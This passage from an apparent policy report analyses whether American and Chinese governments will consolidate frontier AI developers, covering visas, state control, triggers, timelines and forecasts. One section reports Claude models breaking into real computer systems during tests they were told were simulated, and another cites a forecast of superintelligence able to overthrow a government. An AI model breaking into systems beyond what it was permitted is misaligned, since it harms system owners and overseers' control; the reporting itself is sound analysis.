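| Programme | Offer | Why it may miss frontier researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2023 | Work permits for 10,000 holders of American H-1B visas | Open to every occupation |
| European Union, 2025 | €500 million over three years to attract scientists | Covers all sciences and pays mainly for public research |
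| China, 2025 | K visa for young science and technology graduates, who need no employer | Aimed at people early in their careers |
| Canada, 2025 | C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers | Covers many fields and mainly helps universities |

Canada received enough applications to fill its 2023 quota for H-1B holders within two days, so many of them wanted another option. The applications do not show how many moved, or whether any could have helped build a frontier model. Money is also a problem, since a single $100 million signing bonus would use about a sixth of the EU's three-year fund.

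China has recruited scientists from abroad for much longer. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang (2023) found that the branch of its Thousand Talents programme for young scientists attracted able researchers but usually not the very best. Those who returned published more as leaders of their own teams than similar scientists who stayed abroad, largely because China gave them more money and staff. Recruitment may therefore help a country most when it offers researchers the chance to lead their own teams.

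Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. The study ended too early to capture the effects of the visa fee or the June order.

Researchers in other fields have reacted more strongly to American policy. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Yu Xie and colleagues, 2023) found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose by about 75% after the US government began the China Initiative, a 2018 campaign against economic spying that led to investigations of many academics. More recently, a record number of foreign physicists left the United States after finishing their doctorates, according to a report cited by McKenzie. AI researchers can earn far more in America than most academics, which may explain why fewer of them have left.

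Large companies can also hire abroad when they cannot get visas for foreign workers. Britta Glennon, an economist at the Wharton School, found that multinational companies hired about four people abroad, mainly in Canada, India and China, for every ten H-1B visas they failed to get. If Google trained the next Gemini partly in Toronto, the number of developers would stay the same. A new developer would appear only if some of those employees later left to found their own company, which would be easier in a country where their right to stay did not depend on their employer.

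### How long the effects take

Immigration rules add developers slowly. Anthropic released its first Claude model about two years after its founding, and DeepSeek produced V3 in less than two years. Researchers who left the United States at the end of 2026 would therefore be unlikely to have a competitive model before late 2028, even if they found investors and chips immediately. Rules for students take even longer to have an effect, because someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 may not finish until 2032.

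Governments can remove people much faster. A permanent version of the June order could weaken a developer within months. Its foreign staff might join another American developer, but only if the order did not apply there. A rule for the whole industry would therefore weaken every developer and might leave their ranking much the same.

If AI takes over more of the research, as many forecasters expect, the number of experienced people will matter less. In the earlier example, a country with 1,000 experienced people could staff five developers. If AI let 20 people do the work of 200, the same country could staff 50, and chips and money would limit the number of developers long before the supply of people did. A clearance rule that excluded a third of the researchers would then do very little harm to a national project.

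Models could also supply some of the knowledge that developers now get by hiring. A model that can diagnose a failing training run can help a new, inexperienced team, if its developer lets outsiders use it for that. But developers might keep such models to themselves, which would make the few people still directing the research even more valuable and give governments more reason to restrict their movement. Controlling access to the models and chips would still affect the number of developers more than restricting those people would.

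## What would set off consolidation and how fast it could happen

Since June 2026, several events have given the US government reasons to take much more control of AI developers, but its responses have been narrow and haven't changed the number of developers. A bigger shock might lead it to do more. But many of the actions governments could take would take effect too late if AI became transformative within a year or two.

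### Three stages in Washington

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (June 2026) predicts that the US government will increase its control in three stages. In the first, visibility, developers report their training runs, incidents and large computing clusters, and let officials test their models. In the second, conditional permission, the government has a say over which models developers release, who uses them and whether anyone publishes their weights. In the third, operational integration, developers do some of their work in secret for the state, which directs part of their computing capacity and gives them priority for chips and electricity. The government would seriously consider taking ownership only if these stages failed or a crisis struck.

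In practice the stages have overlapped. Visibility still depends largely on voluntary promises, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of safety commitments that six American companies signed on 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the accord binding.

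Conditional permission began before any of this happened, with the Fable 5 order and the delay of GPT-5.6. It may also have gone further than the public knew. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei does not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether these decisions changed any developer's position.

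### Four American triggers

The Cairo Review lists four kinds of event that could push the US government towards operational integration or beyond. At least three have happened to some degree.

One possible trigger is a model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology, especially if its own developer considers it unsafe to release. The cryptography findings of late 2026 come close to this. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the codes that protect the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they restricted access to the findings and are keeping their methods secret.

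VandeHei reports that the administration had asked developers to pause AI code-breaking research, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal it. All three leading developers appear to have agreed. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's nearly stopped in November. News of OpenAI's pause came on 30 November. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA is also considering security clearances for people who do such work, and a right to see important findings first. Because the three companies paused the same research, none gained much on the others. A clearance rule for cryptographers would exclude far fewer people than one for a whole national project.

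Models also broke into real computer systems in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases the company disclosed between July and September. The test instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the Claude models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar cases at Meta and Google. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Commission can fine a developer or restrict its models in Europe but cannot stop the company from training in the United States.

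Another trigger is officials learning too late about a major training run or a jump in capability. There is little public evidence that this has happened. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their cryptography findings promptly, but the government depended on them to come forward. The best public evidence of how fast AI is automating AI research also came from outside the government. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic studying this. Officials can also learn from cloud companies, as they did when Amazon's researchers reported a weakness in Fable's safeguards.

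The military has also grown more dependent on frontier models. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, with the company's engineers working inside the agency. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February, Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek. The Next Web reported that Maven ran Claude at the time. The Cairo Review expects a state this dependent to demand guaranteed access and the right to override a developer's limits. The Pentagon had already demanded this of Anthropic. When the company refused, the Pentagon turned to other suppliers instead of taking Anthropic over.

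The fourth trigger is a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a large loophole in the chip controls. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a news digest, gives an example of such a loophole, relaying a Bloomberg report that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had reached at least two Chinese data centers despite the export ban. After the November rule on rented computing power, Nvidia stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The American response applied to chip sellers and foreign data centers, but not to American developers.

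These responses fit the theory of soft nationalization, but they are weaker evidence of how the government would respond to a larger shock. None of these events seems to have convinced it that a developer was about to lose control of its models or that China was about to take the lead.

### Beijing's five conditions

China has less need to own its AI developers because it already has many ways to steer them. The Cairo Review lists five conditions under which Beijing might consider tougher measures.

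| Condition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| One developer becomes indispensable but resists the state's guidance | Not met: DeepSeek has accepted state investors and is adapting its software to Huawei's chips |
| A model causes a serious safety or political incident | No publicly known Chinese case |
| War, a crisis over Taiwan, or sanctions that threaten access to computing power | Partly met by the American rule on rented chips |
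| American developers cross a dangerous threshold while China relies on private companies with different interests | Arguably met by the cryptography findings |
| Developers escape control through foreign computing power or foreign investors | Partly met, though Beijing has blocked the sale of Manus and put pressure on offshore ownership |

The Cairo Review considers the American threshold perhaps the most important of the five. Two American companies have found weaknesses in codes that protect the internet worldwide and told the US government first. Chinese officials could reasonably want the same early warning from DeepSeek or Moonshot.

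Even then, according to the Cairo Review, Beijing would begin with stricter licensing, guaranteed government access and control over who gets computing power. A seized developer might lose its best researchers and fall behind despite having more chips. But controlling chips can reduce the number of developers without a seizure, so the mildest measures on this list don't necessarily preserve the most developers.

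Action by either the United States or China could also prompt the other to act. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as proof that the US government will not let a company's values override national security. If the NSA brought more of the developers' research under secrecy rules, the Chinese government might see that research as a weapons programme and tighten its control over Chinese developers.

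### How long each action takes

The table compares actions governments have taken with some they have only considered. Google released the first Gemini model eight months after announcing the merger of its two research groups, which is the best measure of how quickly two developers can combine. A merger of companies with different owners would probably take longer.

| Action | Time from decision to effect | How easily it is reversed |
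|---|---|---|
| Ordering a model off the market (Fable 5) | Hours | Easily: the government lifted the order after 18 days |
| Blacklisting a developer (Anthropic) | Three days from ultimatum to announcement | A judge blocked the boycott after 27 days, but the fight over the label has lasted nine months |
| Freezing a rival's supply of new chips | Perhaps days to order, and up to eight months to push the rival off the frontier | Chips can return, but lost research time cannot |
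| Merging two developers' research | About eight months at Google | Very hard after joint training |
| Undoing a foreign takeover (Manus) | Four months to order, and up to six more to carry out | A new sale would need Beijing's consent |
| Passing a licensing law (SAFE AI Act) | Months or years to pass, then 18 months for most measures | Congress would have to pass another law |
| Creating an allied monopoly | At least two years of talks, then time to train a model | Members would have to renegotiate a treaty |
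| Restricting chip exports | Days for sales, years for the number of developers | Sales can resume, but customers may have switched to Chinese chips |
| Changing visa rules | Months for hiring, two years or more for new developers | Researchers who have settled elsewhere may not return |

Even the fastest orders take time to change the number of frontier developers, because a rival has to fall behind first. Under the assumptions used earlier for Belfield's partnership, a developer with as much computing power as the leader could stay at the frontier for about eight months without any new chips, but one with half as much could stay for only three. Smaller developers therefore have much less time to win a court case or negotiate.

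Anthropic's lawsuits show how much the speed of the courts could matter. Judge Lin suspended the boycott in less than a month, soon enough to save even the half-sized developer. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the label and ruled on it nearly seven months after the official notice. If the label had cut off Anthropic's supply of chips, a victory at that point might have come too late to keep the company at the frontier.

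### Forecasts of transformative AI

The shortest prominent forecast would leave too little time for most of the slower actions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They use the term for, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, a level of ability close to transformative capability.

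The forecasters' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's plausible range is wide, from 1.3 to three times the old pace. Their own model had put the chance of such rapid acceleration by November at less than 4%. That is a good reason for the forecasters to shorten their forecast, but also a reason to doubt that their model describes what is happening accurately.

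Patel takes a middle position, expecting AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, giving around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses all human experts before 2029 and a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

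Erdil disagrees with forecasts of short timelines mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips. If progress keeps requiring more chips, chip controls will remain a strong way for governments to restrain developers. But if better software is enough, the first developer to automate its research could get far ahead of its rivals before governments finish writing rules.

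The longest forecasts come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2026. It asked when AI would outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert answered 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, answered 2047. These forecasts assume that it happens before 2100, which each group considered 80% likely. Without that assumption, the experts' figures imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 50% chance only in the late 2050s.

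The panel's timelines probably deserve less weight than the shorter ones. The panel answered before most of the year's advances in mathematics, and its short-term predictions were already looking slow. The median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026, but a preview of Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it most and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

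| Transformative AI arrives | Forecast it resembles | What could still change the number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues | Release orders, an emergency pause, control over chips, and a merger that began by spring 2027 |
| Around 2030 | Patel | Also a licensing law or a merger by act of Congress, and possibly an allied project |
| Around 2040 | Erdil | Also immigration policy, new chip factories and new developers in other countries |
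| Around 2050 | The Forecasting Research Institute's experts | All of these, and later governments could reverse them |

Slow policies can still matter under the shortest forecast if governments began them years ago. The 2022 chip controls helped determine how much computing power Chinese developers have now, but a new rule on chipmaking machines would have little effect by 2028.

A fast action can also give a slow one more time to take effect. Larsen and Dean's 15% limit, for example, might delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. If AI would otherwise become transformative at the end of 2027, that delay would move the date to the end of 2028. The main parts of a SAFE AI Act signed in July 2027 would still take effect a few weeks too late.

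### Whether a crisis would bring a rapid merger

A merger could happen quickly because a frightened government may overcome obstacles that normally stop it. The Cairo Review warns that American developers may keep their independence until a crisis forces officials to improvise, as they did with Fable 5. Some experts think a crisis could come soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an estimate by Christiano, an AI safety researcher, of a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down. The cost of compensating shareholders would be unlikely to deter a president who believed this.

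Congress can also move quickly in an emergency. In July 2008, during the financial crisis, it passed a law that strengthened the government's power to take over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two rival companies that buy home loans from banks. Officials took control of both less than six weeks after the president signed the law, but they never merged the two companies. This precedent shows that a government can seize competitors within weeks but may prefer to keep them running separately while the emergency lasts.

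The main argument against a rapid merger is that the government needs the developers to keep working. Eight months of disruption would use up roughly all of the American lead over China. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill to test top models for dangers, and testing a model is much easier than building one. The government responded cooperatively to the cryptography findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calling cooperation with the companies "essential" to national security.

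However, this dependence protects developers as a group better than it protects any one of them, because a government with three good suppliers can badly damage one and still use the other two. The Pentagon announced its boycott of Anthropic the day before the war on Iran began, even though it was using Claude. It could do this partly because OpenAI was ready to replace Anthropic and Trump's order gave the military six months to phase Claude out.

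The response would also depend on the kind of crisis. Officials who feared that China was about to overtake the United States would be reluctant to accept a merger that set research back eight months. If they instead feared that developers were losing control of their models, delay would be part of the purpose. They would probably order a pause first, since that is faster than a merger, and might use it to merge the companies before letting training resume.

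In a race with China, moving chips to the leading developer would be more tempting than a merger, because the leader could keep working without interruption. Few chips would have to move. In the earlier example of five developers with 10, 8, 5, 3 and 2 units of compute, a new government project would need about 52% of all chips to become the only frontier developer. If the government backed the existing leader instead, it would need to move just under 4 of the 28 units, or about 14%. The leader would then have 13.8 units, and no rival would have more than the 4.6 needed to qualify.

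The second-largest developer would lose about two-fifths of its chips and would sue. Unless a judge suspended the order within weeks, the leader could finish its next training run before the court ruled.

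## Will each bloc end with one developer?

Some forecasters expect that when AI reaches transformative capability, the American and Chinese blocs will each have exactly one frontier lineage. The forecast fails if either bloc still has more than one, however tightly a government controls them. It looks unlikely because in 2026 both governments gained a lot of control over their developers without reducing the number. It could still come true if one American company's AI began improving itself much faster than its rivals' and a worse chip shortage led Beijing to back a single developer.

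Few people have specifically forecast one developer per bloc. A commenter in the online forum discussion *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?* wrote that a few years later there might be only two competitors, the United States and China. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a scenario, has one leading company in each country, OpenBrain and DeepCent. OpenBrain still has American rivals, though in one of the two endings the president shuts down their projects and OpenBrain buys most of their chips. In the scenario, China sends all its new chips to a single site, which ends up with about as much computing power as one leading American company.

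### Aschenbrenner's prediction

The best-known case for an American merger is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI to be able to do a decade's worth of AI research in less than a year, which could give whoever controlled it a decisive military advantage. He thought the government would not leave such a technology to start-ups, especially ones that could not keep secrets. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. He expected the developers to merge more or less voluntarily and Congress to provide trillions of dollars.

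According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and data centers were on track or had come true by May 2026, but most of his political predictions had not come true. The developers had not merged, Congress had not provided the trillions he predicted, and the government had loosened export controls. He also predicted that secret methods would give American companies a lasting lead over open-weight models. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* marks this prediction as wrong and puts the best Chinese models three to six months behind.

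The government has since moved closer to what he predicted, by forcing Fable 5 off the market and getting three companies to pause code-breaking research, but it left the companies separate. His prediction runs until the end of 2028, and he expected the government to act only when AI was close to transformative. So far, his record suggests that rapid progress in AI is not enough to cause a merger.

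One reason is that private investors are already paying for AI, whereas the government had to pay for the bomb and the moon landing because nobody else would. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* notes that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost about 0.4% of American GDP at their peaks, equivalent to roughly $100 billion a year today. Four American technology companies planned to spend six and a half times that in 2026.

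### Why rising costs lead to a few developers

In a research note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson answer three arguments that a single Western project is inevitable. One is that training will become too expensive for more than one developer. They reply that if revenue is more than double the cost of training, a second developer has a reason to enter, because half the revenue would cover its costs.

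Under the revenue rule, a market supports exactly one developer only if the yearly cost of staying at the frontier (C) is between half and all of yearly revenue (R). If R is $200 billion, C has to be between $100 billion and $200 billion. The market has room for at least two developers if C is lower, but if C is higher it cannot support even one, and a government would have to pay, as Schneier and Sanders propose. If C starts at $40 billion and doubles every year while R stays the same, the market supports five developers at first, two after a year, one after two years and none after three. Rising costs alone would thus leave a single developer only briefly.

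Unequal market shares could reduce the number of developers sooner. If the leader takes 70% of a $200 billion market and staying at the frontier costs each developer $70 billion, the runner-up earns at most $60 billion and drops out, even though the ratio of market revenue to frontier cost (R/C) is almost three.

But the cost of staying at the frontier depends largely on what the leader spends. With k = 3, a follower needs a third of the leader's training compute. If every developer spends the same share of its revenue on training, the runner-up stays at the frontier as long as its revenue is at least a third of the leader's. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 was a little over twice what OpenAI's had been five months earlier, so OpenAI would stay at the frontier even if its revenue had not grown since then. Google can also draw on Alphabet's revenue of $400 billion a year.

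Forecasts suggest that future revenue could support two developers, but only if staying at the frontier doesn't cost too much. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 70% chance that the two leading developers would together be earning more than $1 trillion a year in 2030, though only nine people had answered. That much revenue would support both if staying at the frontier cost each less than $500 billion a year. It would support one at most if each needed the trillion-dollar training run that MacAskill expects by the end of the decade. Investors don't seem worried about this yet. In early November, traders on Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* gave about a 65% chance that Anthropic would be worth $1.5–1.75 trillion when it listed its shares.

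Hadshar and Davidson add that antitrust law discourages monopolies and that competition may produce enough new ideas to make up for the duplicated training. Chipmakers also have reason to want several customers, since a single buyer could demand lower prices. Nvidia invested $5 billion in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026 and gave it priority access to new chips, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* (2026).

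Even so, FutureSearch expects such newcomers to arrive late. It forecasts when six well-funded start-ups will first have a frontier model, which it defines as roughly one of the world's top five. Its median dates run from April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence to June 2039 for AMI Labs, founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. The ranges are very wide, with Safe Superintelligence's beginning in November 2027. But if AI becomes transformative before 2030, a new company will probably not replace any American developer that drops out.

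### A leader that outruns the rest

Self-improving AI is a better reason to expect a single developer, because it could turn a small lead into a very large one. Suppose a follower reaches every stage of AI development three months after the leader. At the normal pace, the leader is three months of progress ahead. If the leader's AI makes research ten times as fast, the leader can make 30 months of normal progress in those three months. The follower will get the same speed-up three months later, but by then the leader may have used its advantage to take customers, chips or political power.

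METR estimates that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past. At that rate, a three-month lead would equal six months of progress at its earlier pace. Other developers have still kept up, and the top-ranked developer was still changing in October and November 2026. But public rankings can miss a growing gap because the leading companies keep stronger models for themselves.

Hadshar and Davidson take this danger seriously but think governments can prevent it. They suggest outside oversight of the leader, cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and a duty to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If training compute grows fivefold and methods become three times as efficient each year, a tenfold difference is about ten months of progress.

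Selling weights would limit the leader's power, but rivals might then give up their own models and build on the leader's. A government could therefore prevent one company from dominating and still end up with a single lineage of models.

### Government control and the four outcomes

The remaining argument is that AI will matter so much to national security that the government will have to centralize it. Hadshar and Davidson agree that the government will want to be heavily involved, but point out that it can use defense contracts and partnerships with several companies. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) argues that a new Manhattan Project is unrealistic because the AI industry, with more than $1 trillion of private funding and tens of thousands of participants, is too different from nuclear research.

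The events of 2026 support them, because the government used its power over Anthropic twice and the company stayed at the frontier. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, one market's estimate of what the company would be worth when it went public fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two.

Not everyone who expects much more state control expects a merger. Barnett and Scher think the US government will probably start a national project, but they say the project might combine all the developers or back just one. Forecasters often confuse these possibilities, so it helps to separate four outcomes.

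| Outcome | How it comes about | Does it fulfil the forecast for that bloc? |
|---|---|---|
| One by merger | A single team takes over everyone's chips, staff and code | Yes |
| One by outrunning | Companies stay separate, but all except the leader fall too far behind | Yes |
| Several under tight control | The state reviews models, vets staff and directs some research at each company | No |
| Several with a favourite | One company gets chips, money or contracts first | Only if its rivals then fall below the frontier |

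A developer favoured by the state can become the only frontier developer without a merger. In the earlier American example, the government could make this happen by moving about 14% of all chips to the leading developer. The next table shows which outcome each kind of state action makes more likely.

| State action | American bloc | Chinese bloc |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One by merger | One by merger, or a favourite that gets most of the chips |
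| Government ownership | Several under control, or a favourite if the state owns part of only one | Several under control |
| Approval of new models | Several under control | Several under control |
| Blacklisting and defense contracts | Several under control, or a favourite if the military buys from only one | No comparable case |
| American chip export controls | Little direct effect | A favourite, because scarce chips are worth pooling |
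| Chinese state direction | Little direct effect | Several at present, a favourite if chips run short |
| Compute cap | Several, unless it exempts one project | The same, if China adopts a cap |
| Allied project | One by merger if it replaces the companies, one more developer if it starts afresh | A favourite, if Beijing pools chips in response |
| Immigration and travel rules | Several under control | Several under control |

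Most of these actions lead to state control over several developers, which is also closest to the current situation in both countries. The table shows more ways for China to end up with one favoured developer, mainly because China has fewer chips.

### Whether one bloc would copy the other

An American merger would put more pressure on China than a Chinese merger would put on the United States. In the earlier example, five American developers have 28 units of compute between them, and three of them meet the bar of 3.3 units each. If China has 12 units, it can also support three developers at that level. If the five American developers merge and train with all 28 units, the bar rises to 9.3. China can then support only one developer, and only if Beijing gives it nearly four-fifths of the country's chips.

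If China merged its developers first, its single developer would have 12 units and the bar would rise only to 4. The three American frontier developers each have at least 5 units, so all of them would still clear it. The k rule is unreliable across borders, but the difference in chips is large enough that the direction of the effect is probably right.

Barnett and Scher think an American project could also lead China to threaten sabotage, which might slow or stop the project. American restrictions could help several Chinese developers survive. The Cairo Review predicts that foreign customers who worry about losing access to American models will turn to Chinese open-weight ones, which would bring their developers more users and perhaps more revenue.

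Misunderstanding could lead the US and Chinese governments to tighten control before either has merged its developers. According to The Cairo Review, American analysts often treat Chinese state influence as proof that Beijing has already effectively nationalized its developers. The Cairo Review favors talks on dangerous capabilities and welcomes a suggestion by OpenAI's Chris Lehane for an international body that might include China. A binding deal looks unlikely; in June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 5% chance of a treaty between the two countries to limit AGI before 2030.

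There is little evidence so far that either government is copying the other. Both tightened control in 2026, but each had its own reasons. Neither has merged its developers, so nobody knows how the other would respond if one did.

If one bloc tended to copy the other, both would be more likely to end with one developer. Suppose each bloc has a 20% chance of ending with one. If the two outcomes are independent, the chance of both is 4%. If an American merger raised China's chance to 70%, the chance of both would be 14%. Copying could not raise it above 20%, because that is the chance that the American bloc ends with one developer at all.

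### Probability estimates

In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025), a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy estimated who would build the first AI that makes AI research ten times as fast, assuming an American project built it by 2035. On average, they gave a 34% chance that the US government would lead the project, meaning that officials would decide when to start and stop training and would acquire the finished model.

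| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalized during the project | 4% |
| Company forced by law to build the system | 3% |

Only the consortium necessarily combines developers, and the study defines it so broadly that two companies working together would count even if a third company trained its models alone. The chance of a complete merger is therefore well below 34%, and perhaps below 14%. But one participant pointed out that the government might ban private AGI research and hire the companies' staff for its own laboratory, which would also leave one developer.

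The participants were very unsure, with an average 90% range of 11–61%, and discussion barely changed their answers. In the data they saw on 35 earlier American innovations, the government had led 78% of the very large projects but only 23% of past AI developments, so the estimate depends heavily on which group AI more closely resembles. Four participants thought AI might advance too quickly for the government to organise a project. As forecast AI timelines have shortened, both this objection and the security reasons for a project have become stronger.

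Prediction markets on this topic are mostly about government control or ownership of AI companies. Kalshi, where users bet real money, has one such question. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) and Octagon AI recorded the question's prices. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) collects forecasts without bets. Manifold uses play money, and CoinRithm's *Will a top US AI lab be nationalized by 2030?* tracks one of Manifold's questions.

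| Question | Date of estimate | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| US government controls any American AI company or project before 2029 (Metaculus) | November 2025 | 20% |
| US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 (Kalshi) | 18 March 2026 | 37% (PredictMarketCap) |
| The same Kalshi question | Early June 2026 | 40% (Octagon AI) |
| A top American developer is nationalized by 2030 (Manifold) | February 2025 | 42% |
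| The same Manifold question (CoinRithm) | Mid-June 2026 | 65% |
| US government controls OpenAI or its main technologies before 2030 (Manifold) | February 2026 | 21% |
| Any two top developers merge by the end of 2027 (Manifold) | October 2025 | 47% |

The 65% estimate dates from the week when Fable 5 was offline, and only 39 people had contributed. The Kalshi market was also very small, with 419 contracts traded by early June. None of these numbers deserves much weight, but they are more consistent than they seem, because taking control of some AI project is much easier than taking control of OpenAI in particular.

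The merger estimate is out of date because about half the period it covers has passed without a merger between leading developers. If the risk was spread evenly over the whole period, the chance of a merger in the rest of it is about 27%. A merger of two developers would still leave at least one other American frontier developer.

No prediction market covers whether each bloc will end with one developer. dschwarz, PeterWildeford and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus users *How many Frontier AI labs will there be on Dec 31, 2025?*, and they estimated six worldwide. Asking the same question about each bloc in 2028 would be more useful than opening another market on nationalization.

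### Signs to watch

Some dramatic events would be of little use in predicting the number of developers. In June 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 44% chance that the government would require security clearances for lead researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic before 2028. Such a rule would greatly increase state control, but it would be only weak evidence of a coming merger if it covered every company equally. The signs below are more informative.

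| Sign | Bloc | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The government reserves new chips for one developer | American | Much more likely |
| Congress exempts a merger of leading developers from antitrust law | American | Much more likely |
| Independent testers find one company's unreleased models many months ahead of all others | American | More likely |
| Anthropic and OpenAI both raise enough money to pay for their next training runs | American | Less likely |
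| Meta, SpaceXAI or a new company catches up with the three leaders | American | Less likely |
| Beijing approves chip imports for DeepSeek and refuses them to its main rivals | Chinese | Much more likely |
| Moonshot or Z.ai stops training its own models and adapts DeepSeek's | Chinese | More likely |
| Two or more companies train leading models on Chinese chips | Chinese | Less likely |

The most useful number to follow in each bloc is the ratio of the largest developer's training compute to the second-largest's. If it rises above three and stays there through a full generation of models, the bloc may be down to one frontier developer even if every company is still in business. If it stays below two, the forecast is probably wrong for that bloc unless a merger is under way. Companies rarely publish these figures, so outsiders will have to estimate them from chip purchases, electricity use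 and data center construction.
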